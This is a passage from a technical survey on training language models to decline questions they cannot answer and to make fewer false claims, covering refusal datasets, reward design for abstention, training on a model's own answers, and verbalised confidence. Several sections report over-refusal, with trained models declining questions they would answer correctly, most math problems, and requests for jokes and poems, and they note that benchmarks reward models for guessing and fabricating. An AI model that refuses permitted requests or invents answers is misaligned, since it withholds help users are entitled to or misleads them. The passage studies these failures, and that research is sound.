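Two months later, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built an "I don't know" dataset for Llama 2 7B Chat from the 87,622 training questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The model answered each question ten times, and a program checked whether each response contained the reference answer. If enough of the ten were right, the question counted as known, and one of the correct responses became the training target. Otherwise, the target was a fixed sentence saying that the model did not know the answer. Unlike R-Tuning, this method trains the model only on answers that it can produce itself.

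The developer has to choose a cut-off for how many of the model's answers must be correct before a question counts as known. Suppose the model names the mayor correctly in 4 of its 10 answers. With a cut-off of 3, the question counts as known and the model learns to give the name, while with a cut-off of 5 it counts as unknown and the model learns to decline. The model knows the same amount either way, so the choice of cut-off reflects only how much risk of error the developer will accept.

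The count is also noisy. If the model's true chance of answering a question correctly is 40%, a set of ten answers will contain five or more correct ones about 37% of the time. With a cut-off of 5, the same question would therefore often get a different label from a second set of answers.

Cheng and colleagues mostly used the strictest cut-off, which counted a question as known only if all ten of the model's answers were right. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of counting as known (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the model usually answers many of their "unknown" questions correctly. When they tried lower cut-offs, the trained model gave more correct answers and declined to answer less often.

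They compared several ways of teaching the model to decline. The simplest was an instruction to reply "I don't know" where appropriate, without any training. Another was SFT on the new dataset. They also tried methods that learn from comparisons between answers, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. To get the pairs, they ran SFT on half of the dataset and then sampled answers to the questions in the other half. They preferred a correct answer to a refusal for known questions, and a refusal to a wrong answer for unknown ones.

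| Share of all test questions | Correct answers | Refusals of "unknown" questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
| Best of ten answers, chosen by a reward model | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% |

By the strict cut-off, the model knew the answers to 45% of the test questions. After SFT, it refused about 43% of those (19.2% of all questions). This over-refusal left it with fewer correct answers than the plain instruction did. DPO recovered 10.7 points of correct answers but reduced justified refusals by 7.6 points. Correct answers probably rose because the DPO pairs mark refusing a known question as a mistake, whereas the SFT file only contains examples to copy.

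On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, SFT scored 69.9% and DPO 66.5%. The model knew only about a quarter of those answers, so being ready to decline helped more often. The total in the table therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In that total, declining a question that the model would have got right nine times in ten also counts as a success.

### Whose "I don't know" is it?

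Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on datasets built from the answers of two other models of similar size, Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B. The questions were the same, but the refusals were based on what those models didn't know.

| Source of the refusals | Correct answers | Needless refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.6% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
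| Baichuan | 8.9% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

When trained on Baichuan's refusals, the model gave less than a third as many correct answers as when trained on its own. Mismatched labels may not explain the whole drop, because the borrowed datasets also contained many refusals, which Cheng and colleagues blame for part of the over-refusal. The experiment by Kang and colleagues with randomly placed refusals is a cleaner test because it kept the number of refusals fixed. It also suggests that labels must match a model's knowledge to teach it to consult that knowledge. A later version of the same model may also need new labels.

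Meta used a similar method to train its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the aim was for the model to "know what it knows". The team took passages from the pretraining data, generated questions about them and sampled the model's answers. They scored the answers for correctness and for informativeness. Scoring both matters because a model can avoid errors by being vague, for example by answering "a local politician" when asked who the mayor was. The team wrote refusals for questions on which the answers were consistently informative and wrong.

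This rule assigns refusals to far fewer questions than Cheng and colleagues' strict cut-off, under which even one wrong answer in ten is a reason to decline. A question that the model gets right four times in ten would not get a refusal, because the model's answers are not consistently wrong. Drawing questions from pretraining text also makes it easy to produce many of them, each with a passage that contains the answer. If the passage is wrong, however, the model could be trained to refuse a question it answers correctly.

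### Giving known facts more weight

A cut-off treats a question with four correct answers out of ten exactly like one with none, or exactly like one with ten. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a graded alternative. Llama 3.2 3B answered every training question five times, each time after a different set of three examples, and another model judged the answers against the reference. The number of correct answers then set how strongly the example counted in training:

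weight = (number correct + 1) / 6

An example counted fully if all five answers were correct, and a sixth as much if none were. A special marker meaning "I don't know" followed the reference answer at the end of the target only when all five answers were wrong. Facts the model didn't know therefore stayed in the training data, but with much less influence.

The marking method greatly affected the scores. On SciQ, a set of science questions, exact matching gave a score of zero to 40% of the questions, while the model judge gave zero to 14%. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93–94% of responses, compared with 63–71% for exact matching. Training on the exact-match scores would have taught the model to express doubt about many correct answers that it had worded differently from the reference.

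The weighted model doubted its correct answers much less often than a model trained with R-Tuning. The published figures also make it possible to work out how many wrong answers each model flagged:

| | R-Tuning: right answers flagged | R-Tuning: wrong answers flagged | Weighted: right answers flagged | Weighted: wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 50% | 90% | 11% | 56% |
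| MedQA (medicine) | 75% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 44% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

The weighted model left many more errors unflagged. On SciQ, it flagged less than a quarter of its wrong answers, whereas R-Tuning flagged nearly three quarters. Whether the weighted model is an improvement depends on which harms users more, unflagged errors or needless warnings.

Better labels probably explain much of the drop in needless warnings. When the researchers kept the five-answer labels but gave every example the same weight, the model flagged 22%, 42% and 8% of its correct answers on the three tests, far fewer than with R-Tuning. Weighting the examples roughly halved those figures.

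Accuracy fell slightly compared with ordinary SFT, by 1.2 points on HaluEval, 1.9 on MedQA and 0.1 on SciQ. The marker seems to cause the drop, because a model trained with the weights but no marker did better than ordinary SFT on two of the three tests.

### When a guess pays

All of these methods start with a list of what the model knows. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, because the reward can be set so that declining earns more on average than answering exactly when the model is likely to be wrong.

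Suppose the model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, answering earns p on average. This is never less than 0, so a guess can't lose. If a wrong answer instead costs 1 point and a refusal still earns 0,

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is above 0 only if p is above ½. More generally, if a wrong answer costs c points, answering pays when p − c(1 − p) is above 0, which means when p is above c/(1 + c). A developer who wants answers only above some confidence t can turn this around and set

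penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kang and colleagues' scores of 2 and −3 are equivalent to 1 and −1.5, so their threshold is 60%. The cut-off in a refusal dataset has the same effect. Requiring five correct answers out of ten roughly corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, and requiring all ten corresponds to a very large penalty.

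The formula comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They print 2 points for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They argue that models keep making things up because developers tune them for tests on which guessing raises the score. Pretraining already leaves a base model with such errors. According to their theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests give no credit for declining.

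Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing fabrications. If two models are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will rank higher on nearly all of these tests. They conclude that adding more hallucination benchmarks won't help much while the main ones reward guessing.

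"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the scoring of existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in every question. For example, the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and give the penalty for a mistake. A model that sees the threshold can adapt to each test. If the threshold is hidden, no single model can do best on every test, because lenient tests reward guesses that strict tests penalize. Cheng and colleagues had tried something similar in training. They combined datasets built with different cut-offs and put a number before each question to tell the model how cautious to be. This version had the highest total on Natural Questions, at 72.3%.

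The survey shows what the benchmarks reward, but not how closely developers' training follows them. There is direct evidence, though, of what happens when the training reward itself counts a refusal as an error.

### Rewarding refusals without a list

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues compared two rewards. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so a refusal scored no better than a wrong answer. The ternary reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

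They used an RL algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely when its advantage is positive, meaning it scores above its group's average, and less likely when its advantage is negative. The ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so a group of G answers with R right and W wrong averages (R − W)/G. A refusal therefore has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This produces the 50% rule without anyone listing which questions the model knows, and the questions it should refuse change as the model does. The scorer still needs a reference answer for every question.

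Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and compared the result with other methods. The figures below are for answers given without retrieved documents.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on reference answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| RL with binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
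| RL with ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The binary reward eliminated refusals, as expected from the argument about guessing. The ternary reward reduced wrong answers by 28 points and correct answers by only 1.4 points.

R-Tuning reduced errors much less and lost many more correct answers. In this version, the team replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" for any question that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83.0%. The model trained with the ternary reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Kang and colleagues' "blind guess" would explain R-Tuning's refusals, because mathematics problems look nothing like the training questions, and the usual answer to unfamiliar training questions was "I don't know".

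Zhang, Diao and colleagues had earlier trained models on five tasks at once, found better average precision on a sixth, and described refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. Their models still gave an answer when they expressed doubt, so unnecessary doubt did less harm than an unnecessary refusal would have. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reviews later work and reports that refusal training struggles to generalize across domains, and that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to decline.

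Wei and colleagues also tried listing questions the model could not answer before RL began, then rewarding refusals on those questions with +1 during training. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 points to 32.7. They think the list went out of date as the model learned.

### Models that never decline, or always do

Llama 3.1 declined 15% of the CRAG questions before training, so RL had some refusals to reinforce. If a model never declines, every answer in the group for a question it can't answer scores −1, and training on that question changes nothing because no answer scores above the group's average.

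Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 2 rarely expressed doubt in its answers before they trained it. One remedy is to ask for refusals in the prompt, which made the model decline more than half of the questions whose answers it did not know. Another is a short round of SFT on refusals, which Goldberg proposed and Cheng and colleagues used as the first stage of their DPO training.

Training can also get stuck at the other extreme. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model whose average reward starts out negative because it makes too many errors. Declining raises that average on any question the model usually gets wrong, so the model may learn to decline almost everything before it learns which questions it can answer. Then nearly every answer in a group is a refusal that scores 0, and again there is nothing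 to compare. The paper shows that the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model can also stop pulling the model back.

A developer may be able to control how often the model declines by changing the reward for a refusal. If that reward is a and the model's confidence is p, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is above a, or when p is above (1 + a)/2. A reward of −0.5 should make the model answer above 25% confidence, and a reward of +0.5 only above 75%. Wei and colleagues found that the model declined more often as the reward rose, from 15% of questions at −0.5 to 24% at 0 and 34% at +0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that this reward gives direct control over the balance between accuracy and fabrication.

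The formula gives the best policy for each reward, but a larger comparison suggests that training doesn't reliably find it. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with the same three rewards and tested them on three sets of questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions that the model answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the rewards. Sometimes the share moved in the wrong direction. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions when the reward for refusing was −0.5 and 46% when it was +0.5.

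Some researchers therefore adjust the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, gives a higher reward for refusing questions that the model seems unlikely to answer correctly. It also lowers the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often overall, and raises it when the model refuses too rarely. Adjusting the reward this way again requires an estimate of what the model can do, which the simple ternary reward had made unnecessary.

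### Better refusals or better answers

The usual scores make it hard to tell whether a model has become better at declining questions it would get wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors overall, while the second gives more correct answers. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, so a fair comparison requires both models to answer the same share of questions. The SciQ results for R-Tuning and the weighted method don't allow such a comparison, because the two models flagged very different numbers of answers.

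Zhang, Wang and colleagues made such a comparison with Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model trained to decline, they let the original model answer everything, then withheld its least reliable answers until it answered the same share of questions as the trained one. One measure of reliability was how much several sampled answers to the same question differed in meaning. Another came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

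| Average share of given answers that were wrong | Trained to decline | Original model, least consistent answers withheld | Model trained for accuracy, answers withheld using a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At R-Tuning's answer rate | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| At TruthRL's answer rate | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning did worse than the original model with a filter, while TruthRL did better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% for the consistency filter. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to decline, and its advantage came from giving more correct answers to the questions it did answer.

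To test this explanation, they trained the models with RL for accuracy alone and then applied a filter. With the probe, this method made slightly fewer errors than TruthRL on average, but only because of Qwen3 8B. It made slightly more errors on the other two models, so the two approaches are about equally good at avoiding errors. The filter is easier to adjust, since a developer can change how often the system answers without retraining the model.

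These experiments suggest that much of what looks like learned self-knowledge is ordinary improvement at answering. They used fairly small models and short factual questions, and larger models may behave differently. The filter also needs information about the particular model. A probe has to learn from that model's own answers, each marked right or wrong, and training for accuracy can weaken the confidence signals that other filters use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe after accuracy training, much as a refusal dataset needs new labels when the model changes.

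## Replacing human-written answers with the model's own

A biography of a small-town mayor might contain twenty claims, of which the model being trained knows twelve. Training it on the full biography teaches it to make up the other eight, while training it on "I don't know" teaches it to withhold the twelve it knows. A developer could instead have the model write the biography and train it on the result. That text contains only what the model can already produce, including its errors.

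### Better-informed biographies as worse targets

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried this with the base model Llama 2 7B. The model wrote biographies of 500 people from memory, and then again with documents from a search system. They trained models on these biographies and tested them on 183 other people with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the share that Wikipedia supports. The documents clearly improved the base model's own biographies, raising its score on that test from 39.1% to 55.4%, but the biographies it wrote with documents were not better training data than those it wrote from memory.

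| Training of Llama 2 7B | Share of claims true | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO preferring the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to those from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

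The same model wrote both sets, so a difference in style is an unlikely explanation. The two SFT models differ by only 2.2 points, which is not much on 183 people, while the two DPO models differ by 18 points. In the harmful pairs, the preferred biography contained extra detail that the model could not have supplied from memory. The model seems to have learned to give more detail without having the facts.

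Training the model on biographies it had written did not make it more accurate. Accuracy rose only when FActScore was used to pick out the better ones.

### Own answers for facts, human answers for the rest

People answer many kinds of requests better than a base model does, so Lin and colleagues replaced human answers only where a prompt called for facts. They used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. They sorted the prompts with a model they had fine-tuned on the human answers. A request for a brief history of coffee counted as factual, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon did not. For each factual prompt, they gave the base model up to five similar prompts with their human answers and had it write ten answers, which became the training targets.

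On biographies, the model trained this way got 49.5% of its claims right, compared with 44.7% after SFT on human answers alone. It made 19.5 false claims per biography instead of 26.8, and 19.9 true ones instead of 21.1. On general requests, a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time. With every human answer replaced, including those to creative prompts, the model lost slightly more of these comparisons than it won.

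The gain was smaller on factual prompts from a general test, at 2.8 points, and there was no gain on a third set of questions. The base model had scored 53.1% on biographies when it saw five examples first, so the method recovered only a little more than half of what ordinary SFT had lost.

Nobody checked the model's answers at this stage. The full FLAME method adds a round of DPO in which a scorer with access to retrieved evidence picks the most and least accurate of several answers to each factual prompt. Without those pairs, DPO for helpfulness made the ordinary model write longer answers, with 24.6 true and 35.0 false claims per biography. The full method gave 25.9 true and 28.5 false claims, and the judge rated the two models' general answers about equally.

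### Ranking by evidence or by confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had earlier used no human-written answers in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had Llama 1 7B write ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. They scored every answer for truthfulness, paired up the answers to each prompt, and used DPO to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so the 296 people produced about 13,000 comparisons.

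They scored answers in two ways. In both, GPT-3.5 first split the answer into claims. The evidence score was the share of claims that a fact-checking model found support for in Wikipedia. The confidence score used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. A program grouped matching answers, and the share in the largest group became the claim's score. The answer's confidence score was the average over its claims.

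As Tian and colleagues describe the scoring method, the largest group of answers does not have to agree with the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model then answers "cello" 20 times out of 20, the false claim gets the highest possible score. The score therefore measures how consistently the model answers a question, and it works to the extent that models make fewer mistakes on questions they answer consistently.

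| Llama 1 7B, claims per answer | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Medicine: true | Medicine: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all of its own answers | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| DPO, ranked by evidence | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |

On biographies, both rankings removed most of the false claims, but ranking by confidence also removed about three true ones. On medical questions, ranking by confidence added true and false claims in similar proportion, so accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%. Ranking by evidence raised it to 70.7%. Ranking by confidence did better on medical questions with Llama 2, reaching 70.4% compared with 63.5% after SFT, but the confidence scores came from Llama 1 rather than Llama 2 itself.

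The team used FActScore both to produce the evidence ranking and to score the test results, which could have inflated that method's scores. They therefore paid people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. By this check, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The team did not run a similar human check for the confidence ranking.

Ranking whole answers is also crude, because the better of two biographies may still contain false claims and the worse one may contain true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) masks parts of the answers during DPO for a finer training signal. Its model scored 77.5% with one automatic grader, compared with 56.8% for a model trained with Tian and colleagues' method. With FActScore, the scores were 25.6% and 22.7%, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the grader.

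### The source of the text and the filter

FLAME changed the source of the answers, and Tian and colleagues changed the method of selecting them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) varied both in one experiment. It tested three chat models of about 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2) on three kinds of text (biographies, plots and definitions of medical terms). The training text came from either Wikipedia or the model itself. The researchers split the model's text into claims and kept either a random subset, the claims that the Wikipedia article supported, or the claims that a probe of the model's internal activity classed as true. They also matched the number of claims across the main conditions, because shorter answers tend to be more accurate.

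| Share of claims true in new biographies | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Trained on Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Own text, claims chosen by the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The model's own text, with claims kept at random, beat Wikipedia text in six of the nine combinations of model and text type and lost in the other three. With either real filter, it won in all nine. So the model's own writing was a reliably better target than correct human text only when a real filter chose the claims.

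The probe also beat the Wikipedia check in all nine cases, once by only 0.1 points, even though the claims it let through were less accurate. A likely reason is that the Wikipedia check keeps lucky guesses. If the model guesses that a mayor was born in March and happens to be right, the claim passes, and training on it rewards guessing. The probe may reject the same claim because the model's internal state resembles its state when it makes something up. The probe still depends on an external check, because the researchers trained it on claims that a fact-checker had labelled. For each type of text, those claims covered roughly 150 to 250 people, works or medical terms.

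### Four ways to fit the target to the model

Becker and colleagues compared four methods on the same training data, the English opening prompts and answers from Open Assistant, 3,468 in all. Their main base model was Qwen 3 4B.

| Method | Starting text | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME (SFT stage only) | The model's own answer | None |
| UNIT-cut | The human answer | Those the model finds improbable |
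| Evidence Rewrite | The model's own answer | Those Wikipedia does not support |
| Recall Rewrite | The human answer | Those the model cannot consistently recall |

FLAME and Evidence Rewrite keep the human answer when a prompt does not require facts. In Evidence Rewrite, the model also expands its first answer before the check, because removing claims would otherwise leave little text.

UNIT-cut comes from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. It uses the probabilities the model gives to the words in each claim to estimate how uncertain the model is about it, then cuts the most uncertain quarter of claims. Wu and colleagues found that this made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful but less helpful, since the niche details they removed would also have taught it to give rich answers. Uncertainty was a weak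 guide to truth, as even the best cut-off separated true claims from false ones with an accuracy of about 62%, against 50% for chance. They also tried keeping the whole human answer and adding a list of the uncertain claims at the end, which kept the answers as helpful but left readers to check those claims themselves.

Recall Rewrite tests the model's knowledge more directly. GPT-5 mini, a much stronger model, splits each human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or steps of reasoning. For every other claim it writes five questions, and Qwen answers each of them twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if

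- at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer, and
- no more than two of the five get a contradicting answer.

If each of Qwen's answers independently has a 90% chance of supporting a claim and otherwise contradicts it, the claim passes about 95% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the claim passes only about half the time. This test is far stricter than Gekhman and colleagues' rule for known facts.

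Finally, GPT-5 mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. One human answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten answer omits the 85% figure. Over the whole file, the test removed 21% of the claims that needed knowledge, and 302 answers became refusals.

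### What the scores count

Becker and colleagues tested the models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The score is the average share of supported claims per answer, and refusals count as fully supported.

| Qwen 3 4B | WildHalu score | Biography score | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies |
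|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 74.4 | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 |
| UNIT-cut | 79.4 | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 |

Replacing human answers with the model's own made no difference here. Lin and colleagues saw a gain, but their model was more than fifteen times as large. A 4-billion-parameter model probably puts more false claims into the answers it then trains on. Evidence Rewrite, which starts with the same kind of text and removes unsupported claims, did better than FLAME on both tests.

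Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of the 76.4 points in its Biography score, and the model made only about half as many supported claims as it did after standard SFT. On the 248 people whom both models described, standard SFT produced 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims about these people therefore rose from about 49% to 56%, a much smaller improvement than the 42-point rise in the score.

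The refusals were mostly justified. For 224 of the 252 people the model refused to describe, fewer than 40% of the standard SFT model's claims were true, and its biography was mostly right for only one. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the standard model described a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. Refusals were less reliable on WildHalu, where 8 of the 55 concerned subjects that the standard model had described mostly correctly.

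How often the model refused also depended on the number of refusals in the training file. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them, the model refused to write 66 biographies and its score dropped to 49.7. In the biographies it wrote, 43.9% of claims were supported, slightly below the 45.1% for UNIT-cut. UNIT-cut also produced far more supported claims and takes much less compute to run. On biographies, then, most of the careful recall test's advantage came from teaching the model when to refuse.

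### Known claims and learned refusals

Becker and colleagues made three versions of the Recall Rewrite file to test whether the share of known claims matters in itself. Each version had the same 1,777 prompts with answers and the same 302 with refusals, and only the claims in the answers differed.

| Known claims, as a share of those needing knowledge | WildHalu score | Biography score | Biographies refused |
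|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.1 | 69.9 | 214 |
| 50% | 80.4 | 38.7 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.5 | 38.4 | 4 |

All three models were trained on the same refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known claims learned to refuse often. This fits Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed refusals, since answers full of unfamiliar claims teach the model that it may also assert things it doesn't know.

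The files with 50% and 0% known claims gave almost the same results on biographies, so the harm does not grow in proportion to the number of unknown claims. Making half the claims unknown already removed nearly all the benefit, and a file with 90% known claims might have shown where the benefit starts to disappear. Standard SFT used the original human answers, in which about four fifths of the claims were known, yet that model scored 34.1 on biographies, below the 38.4 of the model trained on no known claims. The original file was larger, its answers were longer, and none of them had been turned into refusals, so any of these differences could explain the lower score. The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the answers in the 0% file were also shorter than those in the 100% file.

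The full method had similar results on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. With Recall Rewrite, the model's Biography score rose from 35.2 to 56.6 and its refusals rose from 3 to 120.

### The editor's mistakes

The best of the four methods kept the human answers instead of replacing them with Qwen's, and used Qwen's replies only to decide what to cut. GPT-5 mini split up the answers, wrote the questions, judged the replies and rewrote the text. The result is off-policy, but Qwen can produce most of the facts in it. The human answer also serves as a reference, so Qwen's errors enter the training data only if the person who wrote the answer made the same ones.

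GPT-5 mini made mistakes that the trained model then learned from. Qwen gave the right year in nine of ten answers about when Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, but three answers named the wrong city, so the claim was removed. About a fifth of removed claims had no contradicting answer. They were removed only because too few answers supported them, sometimes because of a small difference in wording.

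The rewriting step also produced some needless refusals. One prompt asked whether someone who had eaten no food that day could have eaten pizza. The recall test removed nothing from the human answer, but GPT-5 mini replaced it with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." It did the same for requests for a joke and a drawing of a cat. After training, Qwen refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and riddles. Those refusals account for the whole drop in its score relative to standard SFT. A developer could prevent some of them by forbidding a refusal when the recall test has removed nothing.

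### Code that has to run

Training a model on its own answers can fail even in programming, where answers are easier to check. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 8B and 70B models got much better at programming when they trained on data from a larger model. Training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own code did not help and sometimes made it worse.

The team then added a check by running the programs. Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of code, then solved them. A parser and a linter checked each solution for syntax errors and other faults without running it. Llama 3 also wrote tests for each solution, and the team ran the two together. If anything failed, the team gave the model the error message and had it try again. Only solutions that passed every check went into the training data, which held about a million examples. Around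 20% of solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction.

This check can miss errors because, when a solution failed a test, the model could change either one. A program based on a misreading of the problem could then pass tests based on the same misreading. The team describes its methods as approximating correctness. Still, whether a program crashes does not depend on the model's judgment, so running it is a more independent check than asking Llama 3 for a second opinion.

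For explanations and documentation, which cannot be run, Meta started from existing code. Llama 3 wrote documentation for a snippet and then tried to rebuild the snippet from the documentation alone. It compared the result with the original, and the examples it rated highest became training data, drawn from a pool of about 1.2 million. Here the original code served as the reference, although the model itself judged the match. (Later sections take up the biases of such judges.)

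Filtering also changed which problems the model trained on. For other coding answers, the team kept only those that earlier versions of Llama 3 gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell at first because the filter removed too many hard prompts. The team recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed. A filter on factual claims could have a similar effect, since it removes the most data from the topics a model knows least about.

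Training on a larger model's answers helped the smaller Llama models write code, whereas training on better-informed biographies made Llama 2 less accurate. This is probably because a worked solution shows a method that applies to other problems, and a model can often follow it from what is in the prompt. A model can't use a mayor's date of birth to work out anyone else's, and if it has not seen the date before, it can only copy the form of the sentence.

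A model's own samples show what it can produce, and it can produce many more factual claims than it has grounds for. It can write a birth date as fluently from a guess as from memory, and the two sentences may be identical. The grounds for a factual claim lie outside the sentence, in a source or in the model's ability to recall the same fact when the question is reworded. A program itself provides more of the grounds for trusting it, because anyone can run it and see whether it works, even if the model arrived at it by luck.

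## Teaching a model to predict itself

If a model names a town's mayor correctly in 14 of 20 answers, "I'm 70% sure" is a good training target for it, though the right target for another model might be 20% or 95%. Labels for questions about behaviour also come from running the model. For example, someone has to run the conversation to find out whether a model would drop a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"

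In this kind of training, the labels come from the model by construction. An ordinary test on held-out data can show whether the model has learned to predict the labels for new questions, but not whether it does so using information inside itself. That is much harder to show, because the model may only have found patterns in the records that any observer could find. Philosophers call a person's special access to their own mental states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour.

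### Accuracy as a label for confidence

Stephanie Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3 and people find different problems hard, so GPT-3 could not do well by copying how sure a person would sound. They grouped addition and subtraction problems by features such as the number of digits. GPT-3 answered 100 problems from each group, and the share it got right became the confidence label for all 100 answers.

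In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the answer is labeled with 19% confidence. A label like this describes a type of problem, so it can't teach the model to tell a right answer from a wrong one of the same type. Lin and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but found that the labels worked well enough for their purposes.

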